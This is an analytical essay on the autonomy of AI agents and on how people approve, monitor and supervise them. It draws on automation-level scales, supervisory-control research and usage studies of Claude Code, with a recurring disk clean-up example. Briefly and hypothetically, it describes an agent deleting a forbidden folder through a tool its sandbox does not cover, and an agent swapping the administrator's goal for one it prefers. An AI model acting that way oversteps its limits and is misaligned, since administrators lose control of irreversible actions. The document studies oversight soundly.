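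Autonomy also varies by what the agent is autonomous about. Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999), in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, distinguish three grades. An agent with executive autonomy only carries out a plan that its client has fully specified. With planning autonomy, it chooses its own plan for a goal the client has set. With goal autonomy, it can have or find goals of its own. "Delete `laptop-backups`" would give the disk-space agent executive autonomy, and "Free at least 200 GB" gives it planning autonomy. It doesn't have goal autonomy, because its sub-goals all serve the administrator's target.

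Planning autonomy comes in degrees. An agent has more of it when the client specifies less of the task, leaves more decisions to the agent, or relies on the agent to check the result. In the disk example, the agent measured the free space at the end, so the administrator had handed over the checking as well.

When an agent tries to be helpful, it can be hard to tell whether it is choosing means or ends. Falcone and Castelfranchi describe "hyper-critical help," in which an agent serves an interest its client overlooked instead of doing what the client asked. Suppose the disk-space agent finds that the disk is failing and copies the audit exports to another machine rather than freeing space. It is still acting on the administrator's behalf, so it has not acquired a goal of its own. But it has changed which of the administrator's goals it pursues, and the administrator may well object.

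When something goes wrong, people seem to care more about who chose the means than about who chose the goal. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave participants a fictional story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. In one version the user ordered the hacking, in another the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, and in a third the AI chose the goal too. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party had caused the losses. The AI's average rating was 62 when the user ordered the hacking, 80 when the AI chose the means, and 78 when it chose both means and goal. The user's average ratings, in the same order, were 82, 51 and 48.

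In the first comparison, the user orders a crime in one version but makes an innocent request in the next, which could explain much of the fall in the user's rating. Whether the AI chose its own goal made no significant difference to how far participants thought the AI had caused the losses.

### Is autonomy a design choice?

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability and its agency. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and agency as the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which may be anything that prompts an action. In their example, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs continuously in the background, processing large volumes of calculations without supervision, has low agency and high autonomy. Another agent has many tools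 but asks its user for feedback before it continues, so it has higher agency and lower autonomy. To separate autonomy from capability, they describe five ways of running one agent with the same model, tools, environment and research request, in which the user's role ranges from operator to observer.

An agent's authority is what it is permitted to do, which can differ from the autonomy it exercises. If an administrator permits the disk-space agent to delete anything outside `audit-exports` without asking, and the agent asks anyway, it uses less autonomy than its authority allows. If the administrator forbids it to touch `audit-exports` and it deletes the folder through an outside tool that the sandbox does not cover, it acts with full autonomy but no authority. Capability can change while both stay the same. A better model in the same harness will make fewer mistakes about which folders matter,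 but it will still need approval for every command if the harness requires it.

The Mars rovers show that people can hold a capable machine to a low level of autonomy, but doing so takes more time as the machine improves and its runs get longer. If each approval takes 30 seconds, approving every call adds two and a half minutes to a run of five calls and two and a half hours to a run of 300. Bradshaw and colleagues cite David Woods and Erik Hollnagel's "law of stretched systems", which holds that people exploit any improvement in a system to work at a new intensity and tempo. Falcone and Castelfranchi give another reason to expect pressure to grant more autonomy. Delegation is most useful where the client lacks the agent's local knowledge or expertise, and a client who lacks these cannot specify the steps in advance.

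This pressure comes from more than capability. Anthropic found that Claude Code's longest uninterrupted runs lengthened smoothly across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause and that existing models could operate with more autonomy than they do. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* links the increase to users' growing trust. Developers and users can therefore choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, but they are unlikely to do so without deliberate effort.

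The test that Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy also reintroduces capability. Evaluators would first run an agent on a set of tasks without any help, and an agent that reached the required success rate would get the highest level. Otherwise, they would increase the user's involvement each round until the agent succeeded, and assign its level by how much involvement it needed. An agent that has to wait for approval would stall in the first round and rightly get a lower level. But a careless agent that never waits for anyone could also get a lower level, because it fails the first round by deleting the wrong folders. The test would then rate it as less autonomous because it is not self-sufficient, even though nothing restrains it. An administrator who relied on that rating could miss a clear case of over-trust.

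### When the agent decides whether to ask

If the harness holds every delete command until somebody approves it, the people who configured it have settled the agent's autonomy over deletions, whatever the model generates. If the only safeguard is a sentence in the prompt telling the agent to ask before it does anything consequential, the agent's autonomy also depends on what the model classes as consequential. Falcone and Castelfranchi discuss instructions of this form, "if it is the case, then do x", where the agent has to work out whether the condition holds. A model that classes 22-month-old laptop backups as rubbish will not ask about them, but a different model in the same harness, with the same instruction, might. The two agents therefore have different amounts of autonomy over the same deletion, even though the person who wrote the instruction made only one design choice. Feng and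 colleagues list how an agent can reliably know when to seek approval among their open questions.

Digital Watch reports that, on complex tasks, Claude Code pauses to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. Much of the human involvement in those tasks therefore begins when the model asks a question.

Training a model's tendency to ask is arguably design too, but developers can only estimate the result by testing, whereas they can read a rule in the harness and know what it covers. It seems more accurate to say that design can set an upper limit on an agent's autonomy, and that the model's behaviour helps determine how much of that autonomy the agent uses. The certificates that Feng and colleagues propose fit this reading, because an outside body would certify the maximum level at which an agent can operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after a change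 in the agent's tools or environment.

### Autonomy as one of four properties

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. This definition describes what an agent can do more than how its developers have set it up. They adapt the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels for self-driving cars into a scale from A.0, where a system can act only as its principal (the person or group directing it) dictates, to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight.

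The middle of the scale conflates self-sufficiency with self-directedness. At A.3, a system can do most tasks independently but relies on its principal's input for critical decisions. The disk-space agent would be at A.3 if it could not judge the backups without help, or if it could but the harness made it wait. To raise the level, the administrator would need a better model in the first case but only a different setting in the second.

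Bradshaw and colleagues object to any single scale of autonomy, partly because a job consists of many functions that people and machines can divide differently at any moment. Within one minute, the disk-space agent may list folders with nobody watching and then wait for permission to delete one.

The scale is more useful alongside the three other properties that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade: efficacy (an agent's power to affect its environment), goal complexity, and generality across domains. Grading autonomy separately from these keeps people from mistaking high autonomy for high danger. A program that recommends trades and one that executes them may work with equally little supervision, but only the second can lose money directly.

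Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score efficacy by combining the size of an agent's impact with the kind of environment it works in. An agent with limited powers scores E.1 in a simulation and E.3 in the physical world. They place mediated environments, where an agent affects the world only through people, between these two. A live file server fits none of the three categories, because a deletion there takes effect without a human intermediary, involves no physical object, and may be impossible to undo. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that reversibility could be added to the score, and for the disk-space agent it would matter more than the type of environment.

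They also conclude that full autonomy is not a desirable goal unless a system's efficacy is wholly contained and its capabilities are robustly aligned and significantly limited. An agent that cleans up a throwaway copy of the server could meet the first condition, because nobody would lose anything if it deleted the wrong folder.

### Stating how autonomous an agent is

For oversight, the most useful definition keeps Castelfranchi's relation and adds a period of time:

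*An agent is autonomous from a person, for a given decision and a given period, to the extent that it makes and carries out that decision during that period without the person's involvement.*

Involvement here means approving a step, correcting it, or watching with the power to stop it. In the disk example, if nobody had to approve the deletion or was watching it, the agent was autonomous from the administrator in choosing and deleting `laptop-backups` between the request and the final message. It had no autonomy in setting the 200 GB target.

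Whether an agent counts as autonomous depends on which person the statement names. Feng and colleagues allow for one AI system to direct another, as do Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. If a second agent approves the deletion, the first is supervised but still autonomous from every person in the company. Even when the administrator approves it, the former employee whose files are in the folder may have had no part in the decision.

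The decision and the period need to be equally specific. An agent that searches the server for three hours and then asks for approval to delete a list of folders was autonomous in searching for that time, but has no autonomy in deleting. If it instead deletes the folders at midnight and the administrator reads the log at nine the next morning, the administrator was absent for the deletion, however carefully they read the log.

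## Which parts of a decision can be handed over, and what role is left to the person?

Searching the server and deleting a folder are separate parts of one decision, and an administrator can hand over the first while keeping the second. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide such work into four kinds of function. Designers can automate each to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. The four match the steps of the agent loop:

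- *Information acquisition* is perceiving. In the disk example, it means listing the folders with their sizes and dates.
- *Information analysis* is evaluating, such as working out which folders have fallen out of use.
- *Decision and action selection* is deciding, here settling on `laptop-backups`.
- *Action implementation* is acting, which means running the delete command.

A car's navigation system automates the parts of a decision to different degrees. It gathers and analyses traffic data with almost no help, contributes to the choice of route by proposing one, and leaves all the steering to the driver.

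Dividing the work this way is harder when a language model evaluates and decides in one stream of text. It is easiest to separate deciding from acting, because the harness can hold the tool call until the administrator approves it. To make the decision too, the administrator has to ask for a report on the old folders without a recommendation, and the agent may still describe a folder in a way that favors deleting it. To keep the agent from choosing which folders to look at, the administrator can run a fixed script that lists every folder and give the agent the output.

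Parasuraman and colleagues decide how far to automate each function by looking first at how automation affects the performance of the person who works with it, and then at its reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. On the server, a mistaken deletion may do serious harm, while a mistaken listing can do harm only if nobody catches the error before the deletion. This seems to favour automating the perceiving heavily and the deciding lightly, provided the administrator has some independent way to check the listing.

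### The ten-level scale

The idea that automation comes in degrees is older than the four-part model. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, had already helped to write a ten-level scale. It appeared in a review of remotely controlled undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms by Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Nobody at the time could build an undersea robot that worked alone, and steering every movement from the surface was slow and clumsy, so engineers needed a way to describe the arrangements in between. In the version that Parasuraman and colleagues made standard, the levels run roughly as follows:

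1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer sets out all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to object, then acts.
7. It acts and always reports afterwards.
8. It acts and reports only if the person asks.
9. It acts and reports only if it decides to.
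10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

If the harness waits for the administrator's approval before deleting `laptop-backups`, the deletion is at level 5. It would be at level 6 if a hook waited ten minutes for an objection before letting the deletion proceed, and at level 7 if an overnight run deleted the folders and then emailed a list of them.

The steps vary in size and in what they measure. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the person sees, levels 5 and 6 in what happens if the person does nothing, and levels 7 to 9 in what the person learns afterwards. If the administrator has gone home, the folder is still there in the morning at level 5 but is deleted after ten minutes at level 6. No other single step makes as much difference to the files. The scale also leaves out where the options came from. An agent at level 3 may have narrowed them after a thorough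 search or after reading one list of dates.

### Direct control, shared work and supervision

Each arrangement gives the person a different job. Under direct control, the person performs every step. In *Telerobotics*, Niemeyer (2016) defines direct control of a robot as controlling its motion without automated help, and places it at one end of a range. At the other end is supervisory control, where the person gives commands and receives feedback at a very high level and the robot needs substantial intelligence of its own. An administrator who types each command and reads each result has direct control of the server. They know exactly what has happened, but they can work only as fast as they can type and read.

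Direct control showed its limits early in space operations, where signals can take seconds to arrive and an operator who moves a distant robotic arm has to wait to see the result before moving it again. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, recounts that supervisory control offered a way around this delay. It also helped when there was no delay but the arm had to react faster than a distant operator could, such as to avoid dropping an object. Software agents raise the same difficulty because they can issue commands faster than an administrator can judge them.

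Between the two ends, the person and the machine divide the work as partners. They can *share* control by working on the same task at the same time, or *trade* it by handing the whole task over and perhaps taking it back later. The administrator and the agent share control of the clean-up when the administrator asks the legal department about `audit-exports` while the agent checks `laptop-backups` for open files. They trade control if the administrator hands the whole clean-up to the agent.

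Some researchers object to calling this a partnership. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) argues that computers are not teammates or collaborators, and that designers who stop thinking of them that way will make better use of capabilities that people lack, such as advanced sensors and information-dense displays. He also wants it to be clear that people are responsible for the result. A person can accept this and still divide a task with an agent. The administrator needs to know which folders the agent has checked, but doesn't have to suppose that the agent shares the blame if something goes wrong.

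A supervisor does still less of the work by hand. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, explain that the term "supervisory control" comes from the way a manager works with staff. The manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and then summarise the results. In the strict sense of the term, one or more people set the initial conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it. The computer closes the control loop itself, meaning it senses the effects of its actions and responds without waiting for the person.

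In an MIT laboratory system from the late 1970s, for example, an operator could teach a robot arm to take a nut off a bolt by guiding it through half a turn and pressing buttons to record the positions. The operator then added a test in which the arm pulled on the nut and, if the resistance was above a set force, went back and turned it again. The arm repeated this until the nut came free and then returned control to the operator. The disk-space agent checks its own results in the same way when it measures the free space after a deletion.

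Sheridan and Hennessy describe five tasks that make up the supervisor's work:

1. *Plan.* Decide what the computer should do, including any sub-goals. The administrator decides that the server needs 200 GB and that old files should go first.
2. *Instruct.* Put the plan into the computer, which Sheridan also calls teaching or programming it. For an AI agent, this means writing the request and setting the permissions.
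3. *Monitor.* Watch the automatic operation and make small adjustments. The administrator follows the session and types a correction when the agent looks in the wrong place.
4. *Intervene.* Break into the loop to stop a task, start another or take over by hand.
5. *Learn.* Use the experience to plan better. After losing a folder that somebody needed, the administrator adds a rule about former employees' files.

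These tasks repeat at different speeds. The supervisor alternates between watching and adjusting at very short intervals, returns from intervening to instructing less often, and carries lessons from one plan to the next over long periods. In *Automation*, Sheridan later adds a sixth task, diagnosing problems, between monitoring and intervening. The addition is useful for AI agents. If the free space stays at 60 GB after a deletion, the administrator has to find out whether the command failed or the files went to a recycle bin before they can give a sensible correction.

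AI agents change the first step of this job, planning. Sheridan and Hennessy include sub-goals in the supervisor's planning, and they say a supervisory system can never be completely closed because the person must be able to set those sub-goals. The disk-space agent sets most of its own sub-goals, which leaves the administrator little to plan beyond choosing a number.

The instructions a person gives an agent can be just as incomplete. In Sheridan's account of telerobots, the supervisor passes on goals, constraints, plans, contingencies, assumptions, suggestions and orders. The machine reports its accomplishments, difficulties and concerns, and sends raw sensor data on request. The instruction "Free at least 200 GB" gives only a goal. An administrator who wants to supervise the agent could add a constraint ("nothing from the legal department"), an assumption ("the laptop backups also exist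 on tape") and a contingency ("if you can't reach 200 GB without them, stop and tell me"). Writing such instructions is part of the interpreter role, in which a person turns purposes into directions for an agent and explains its results to those affected.

### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

Feng and colleagues define their five levels of autonomy by the role the user plays. In the disk example, the roles would work like this:

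- *Operator.* The user plans and drives the work, and the agent helps on request. It may suggest a command but runs nothing without approval.
- *Collaborator.* Both plan, delegate and carry out tasks. The administrator can edit the agent's plan, keep the audit exports for themselves, and take over the agent's share at any time.
- *Consultant.* The agent plans and works for long stretches, and asks the user for knowledge and preferences. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over or to edit its output directly. The agent might ask which records the company has to keep.
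- *Approver.* The agent contacts the user only about something it cannot resolve alone, such as a missing password, a failure or an action that needs permission. It chooses `laptop-backups` and asks for a yes or no.
- *Observer.* The agent makes every decision. The user can read a log of what it does and has an emergency off-switch, but cannot redirect it.

An agent may question both a consultant and an approver before it acts, but it asks them different kinds of question. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent writing a research report. It may ask a consultant what the report needs to achieve, whereas it tells an approver which format it has picked and asks for confirmation. If the approver refuses that format, the agent will offer others, but it still chooses the options.

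The approver's job also differs from that of Sheridan's supervisor, who monitors the work and decides when to step in. An approver can wait for requests, and so may miss anything the agent does not flag. Feng and colleagues worry that disengaged approvers will rubber-stamp the requests they receive. An observer can monitor the agent and learn from what it does, but can intervene only by shutting everything down.

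Feng and colleagues match roles to tasks rather than ranking them from worst to best. They recommend the operator role for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and for people who want to build a skill. They recommend the approver role for tasks with many low-stakes decisions, where a mistake would do little harm and constant questions would wear the user out. They think the risks of having only an observer will usually outweigh the benefits, with possible exceptions where the agent works in a closed environment or where a person's involvement would make the result worse. By this advice, the approver role is a poor fit for a deletion that may destroy the only copy of somebody's files. The administrator would learn more as a consultant, if the agent asked whether anyone still needs files from former employees' laptops.

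### The two meanings of "co-pilot"

Product names such as Microsoft Copilot imply that the software assists and the person decides. Feng and colleagues place such products at their lowest level of autonomy, with the user as operator, because the software typically stays in the background until the user asks for it. An administrator using such a product chooses the folders and can ask the software to draft a command or explain an error.

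People also use "co-pilot" the other way round when they talk about how work is changing, to say that the agent is now the pilot and the person the co-pilot. The administrator then sets the target, watches the run, answers questions and takes over if something goes wrong. Depending on how much the agent asks, the administrator may be a consultant, an approver or little more than an observer. These two uses describe nearly opposite arrangements, so a company that announces "a co-pilot for system administrators" has not told its staff which one to expect. "Operator" is similarly ambiguous. OpenAI gave the name to an agent, while Feng and colleagues use it for a person in charge of the work and class OpenAI's agent at the collaborator level.

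Carrying out a task is separate from being in command of it. An airline captain and co-pilot take turns at the controls, and the one not flying monitors the other, but the captain remains in command throughout. Similarly, doing the steps of a clean-up is separate from having the last word on it. *Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 design standard, requires that automated systems never remove the user from command, because the user is ultimately responsible for the task and automation can fail. An administrator who has stopped typing commands can still be in command in this sense if they can overrule the agent in time.

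### The disk-space task under three arrangements

The table shows who performs each stage when the administrator uses the agent as an assistant, approves its proposals, or lets it act within limits set beforehand.

| Stage | Agent assists | Agent proposes, administrator approves | Agent acts within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Administrator chooses what to check and reads the results | Agent chooses what to check and reads the results | Agent |
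| Evaluating | Administrator, with explanations from the agent on request | Agent, which sends a short summary | Agent |
| Deciding | Administrator | Agent picks a folder; administrator says yes or no | Agent, among the folders the administrator has allowed |
| Acting | Administrator runs the command | Harness runs the agent's command after approval | Harness runs the agent's command at once |
| User's role | Operator | Approver | Observer during the run |
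| Level of the deletion | 1 to 4, depending on the help requested | 5 | 7, if the agent always reports |

In the middle arrangement, the administrator formally decides. The request might read: "Delete `laptop-backups`? 260 GB, unchanged for 22 months, no open files." Even if all of that is true, the administrator sees only what the agent chose to look for and report. They don't learn that the agent never requested last-access dates, or that deleting `audit-exports` would also have met the target. Three old folders of 40, 230 and 260 GB give eight possible combinations to delete, counting none at all. Six of them would free at least 200 GB, but the administrator can only accept or refuse the one the agent proposed.

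The FAA standard describes a related problem, in which none of the automated options fits the situation and the user has no others. For example, an administrator might prefer to move the backups to a cheaper disk, but the agent has offered only to delete them. Rejecting the proposal keeps the backups safe for now but gives the agent no information about the cheaper disk.

Some filtering is unavoidable, though, because twenty old folders would allow more than a million combinations and nobody could use a complete list. Sheridan and Hennessy say that a supervisor should ideally get all the information appropriate to a decision and no more, in the most understandable form, along with possible courses of action or their likely results. But whoever judges what is appropriate has already shaped the decision. The administrator can take back some of that influence by fixing in advance what the request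 must include, for example the runner-up, each folder's owner and last-access date, any checks the agent skipped, and an alternative to deletion. A hook in the harness could reject a proposal that left out any of these.

An administrator may even have more influence over what the company loses under the arrangement in the last column, where nobody approves the deletion, than an approver who reads one line and clicks yes. This would be the case if the administrator spent ten minutes listing the folders the agent may touch and configured the harness to copy each one to another disk before deleting it. The levels rank the two cases the other way, with the approver's deletion at level 5 and this one at level 7.

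### Objections to ladders of levels

Shneiderman thinks this sort of ranking misleads designers. On a single line from human control to computer automation, every gain in automation looks like a loss of control. Shneiderman draws two axes instead, one for each, and sorts technologies by where they fall:

- Airbags and pacemakers have high automation and low human control, because there is no time for a person to act.
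- Piano playing and cycling have high human control and low automation, because people want the mastery.
- Clocks, mousetraps and land mines are low on both.
- Surgical robots can be high on both, since the machinery lets a surgeon make more precise incisions in places that are hard to reach.

Shneiderman recommends combining high human control with high automation when a task is complex, poorly understood and varies with its setting. Too much automation can be dangerous. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX believed that its automatic flight-control system could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and the company did not train pilots to override it. Too much human control can also be dangerous, because people can make deadly mistakes that a simple interlock would prevent. One such interlock stops pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear detects that the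 plane is on the ground.

The disagreement depends on what "control" means. If it means the right to make a particular choice, giving more of it to the agent leaves less for the person. Letting the agent delete `laptop-backups` without approval, for example, takes away the administrator's veto. But control can also mean the ability to bring about the result one wants, and both can gain that. An agent that maps the whole server, finds each folder's owner and makes every deletion reversible for 30 days does more of the work and also lets the administrator do things that were impractical before. Shneiderman is right about this second kind of control. The levels still describe the first kind correctly, and the first kind matters most when an action cannot be undone.

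Shneiderman is less fair to the four-part model, which he says also implies that full automation is the goal. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far, and they judge the answer mainly by its effects on people. The older scale has taken on a meaning its makers did not intend. Sheridan acknowledged this in 2000, in a remark Shneiderman quotes, writing that the levels had been "taken more seriously than were expected". A 2012 report by the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found the levels unproductive as a basis for a development roadmap. At a National Academies event, the engineer Mary Cummings cautioned against focusing on specific numbers.

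Bradshaw and colleagues' objection to any single scale of autonomy also applies to the person's role, because a single level can't show how that role changes during a task. In the five-pass run, the administrator went from planner to onlooker and, if the harness prompted for approval of the deletion, to approver for perhaps ten seconds. "Level 5" describes only those ten seconds of the run. Averaging the levels across the run would be worse, because supervising a hundred listings does not make up for leaving a deletion unsupervised.

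Some AI companies treat an agent's ability to earn money on its own as a sign of danger. Feng and colleagues show how the label "needs approval" can mislead in such a test. An agent that needs only a simple approval from its user to earn money would fail the test, but in practice it is about as risky as one that passes. Requiring approval reduces the risk only to the extent that the user might refuse.

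Ladders also leave out coordination. *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types*, a paper on driving, contrasts a "who does what" view of automation with a "how to work together" view. Levels come from the first view, which divides a task into pieces and assigns each piece to a person or a machine, and they cover only one person working with one automated system. On the company's server, the administrator might approve the deletion of `laptop-backups` while a second administrator is restoring files from it. The deletion would be a mistake even though every stage had a clear owner. To prevent it, the agent would have to announce the deletion beforehand, where the second administrator would see it.

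Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation changes what people do and can impose new coordination demands on them. Shneiderman cites a law proposed by the roboticist Robin Murphy, that every robotic system will fall short of its intended autonomy and leave people without adequate ways to coordinate with it. If the disk-space agent stops halfway because it lacks a password, the administrator has to work out which folders it has deleted, which it has ruled out and why, and the agent's level of automation does not specify whether it will provide that information.

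### What the levels are still good for

Researchers disagree about whether designers should keep using levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the existing data on human performance can support design decisions in complex workplaces. They ask why design guidance still relies on a model of questionable predictive value. They were replying to David Kaber, an engineer who had called for fuller descriptions of how people respond to each level, so that designers could use them. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, repeats that call and gives the levels for self-driving cars as an example of a scheme that needs more detail. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the approach and argues that refining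 the underlying model can answer some of Kaber's concerns.

The model that Wickens defends predicts that a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater trouble when it fails, according to slides published by NASA. One reason for the trouble is that people may lose track of what the system is doing and then respond poorly to a failure. The slides propose making the automation's workings visible to reduce the trouble while keeping the benefits. The prediction is broadly plausible for the disk-space agent. An agent that runs all night saves more work than one that stops at every command, but if it misjudges what counts as unused, the administrator has more missing folders to reconstruct in the morning. Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts still apply to more exact forecasts, such as how many errors a company would avoid by moving from level 7 to level 5.

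Levels of automation are more defensible as a list of possibilities. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) recounts that designers traditionally gave each task either to the person or to the machine. Intermediate levels offered a way to keep people involved. An administrator who thinks only of "manual" and "automatic" may overlook other options on the scale, such as an agent that offers three candidates or one that waits ten minutes for an objection.

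The levels can also serve as settings for particular decisions, as long as nobody adds them up into a score for the whole agent. The administrator could let the agent list and measure folders without asking, but require it to present at least three candidates, with the owner and last-access date of each, and wait for approval before moving a folder to another disk. The harness could block permanent deletion. If the company later starts making nightly copies of the server and tests that it can restore them, the administrator could replace the approval step with a ten-minute window to veto each move and leave the other settings as they are.

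## How do people's roles change once they work with agents?

An administrator who requires an agent to wait for approval can remove that requirement a week later, and many people do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions to measure how much people leave to agents and how this changes as people gain experience.

For this study, Anthropic counted any AI system with tools for taking action as an agent. This definition leaves out goals and planning, but it let the researchers find agents in their records by looking for tool calls. Records of Claude Code sessions, which are mostly programming, contain whole runs, including when users stepped in. Records from the public API, which other companies use to build products on Anthropic's models, cover more kinds of work, but only as separate tool calls that the researchers could not join into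 runs.

One measure of autonomy in Claude Code is how long a turn lasts. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. Most people were therefore still trading short messages with the agent, and long unattended runs were rare.

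As Anthropic acknowledges, turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, partly because a faster model finishes the same job in a shorter turn. It also doesn't show whether an administrator is reading every command, ready to interrupt, or is away from the computer.

Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by cause. These were the common ones:

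| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other clues to a problem | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
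| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude offered its user a choice in 35% of these stops, which makes the user a consultant in Feng and colleagues' terms. It asked for access or approval in 23%, which makes the user an approver. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

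### Do experienced users supervise differently, or less?

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise differently, watching the run and stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each action.

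This reading fits both trends. An administrator who approves each command can refuse a deletion at the prompt, and so seldom needs to interrupt the agent with the Escape key. With auto-approval on, interrupting is the main way left to stop a bad command, so a person who still cares about the result is likely to interrupt more.

But the number of interruptions depends both on how closely people watch the agent and on how often it goes wrong. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats that fall as a good sign about the model, and the rise in interruptions among experienced users as a sign of active monitoring. Either reading may be right, but Anthropic notes that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The rises in auto-approval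 and interruption also do not establish that the same people are doing both. And people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start than those who stopped after ten.

Interviews give little support to the idea that people actively monitor agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who used agents regularly, 12 of them at Microsoft. The developers rarely watched an agent as it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. They noticed trouble from indirect signs such as an unusually long run. This fits Anthropic's data, in which people made 17% of interruptions because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. One developer found that a redirected agent did not get back on track, and so preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

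These developers did most of their oversight before and after the run. Beforehand, some listed things the agent must never delete, drafted a plan with it, and split the work into pieces small enough to test. Afterwards they reviewed the result. The interviews date from July and August 2025, when runs were shorter, but *Hedwig* (2026) also found a preference for occasional contact in its survey of 21 experienced users. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened.

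Supervision of this kind depends heavily on the final review, and reviewers are under strain. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a practitioner whose weekly code changes grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000, and another whose team had a backlog because agents produced code faster than people could review it. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed took shortcuts, such as assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests, or that the agent had followed its plan. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), most developers found supervising agents demanding even when their workload had gone down. The study proposes, as a hypothesis for others to test, that this strain leads people to approve code they don't fully understand.

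People may not notice that they have started to check an AI's work less. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) sensibly adjusted their effort to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. But some stayed busy in a session without thinking about its content, and one realised how little they had been checking only when the AI cited an article that did not exist.

On this evidence, experienced users probably do supervise differently, mainly by moving their effort to the start and end of a run. Whether they also supervise less depends on the work. A programmer who skips the middle of a run can still test the code and discard it, but an administrator who does the same learns only from the final report that `laptop-backups` is gone. Anthropic likewise notes that the shift away from approving each action may be slower in fields where checking an agent's work takes as much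 expertise as doing it. Supervision also appears to be less common on harder tasks. On the public API, humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones.

### Which decisions people keep

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and credited each to the person or to Claude. Planning decisions included what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done, while execution decisions included which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

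A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took around ten actions per prompt. It took about eight when people made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

This division can leave important decisions to the agent. In the disk example, "which files to change" counts as execution, so the choice of `laptop-backups` would probably be one that people usually leave to the agent. The percentages also give every decision the same weight, so an administrator could make most of the planning decisions and still have no say in the decision that destroys somebody's files.

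The study also rated how well each person seemed to understand the subject of their task, rather than programming in general, on a scale from novice to expert. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can tell Claude exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce and catch the case it gets wrong. A prompt typically led to five actions and 600 words of output in novice sessions, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions.

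People with more expertise also got better results. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the person achieved what they set out to do and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novice sessions met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions that ran into trouble, novices abandoned 19% without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Results differed less by occupation. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, and everyone else in about 26%.

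The researchers compared sessions of the same kind, value, month and subject, which makes it less likely that experts simply chose easier work. A harder problem is that the classifier judged expertise from the same transcript used to measure the outcome. One of its signals was whether the person corrected Claude or Claude corrected the person, so someone may look more expert because their session went smoothly. The researchers also could not see whether anyone later used the work, and they left out sessions that ran without a person present.

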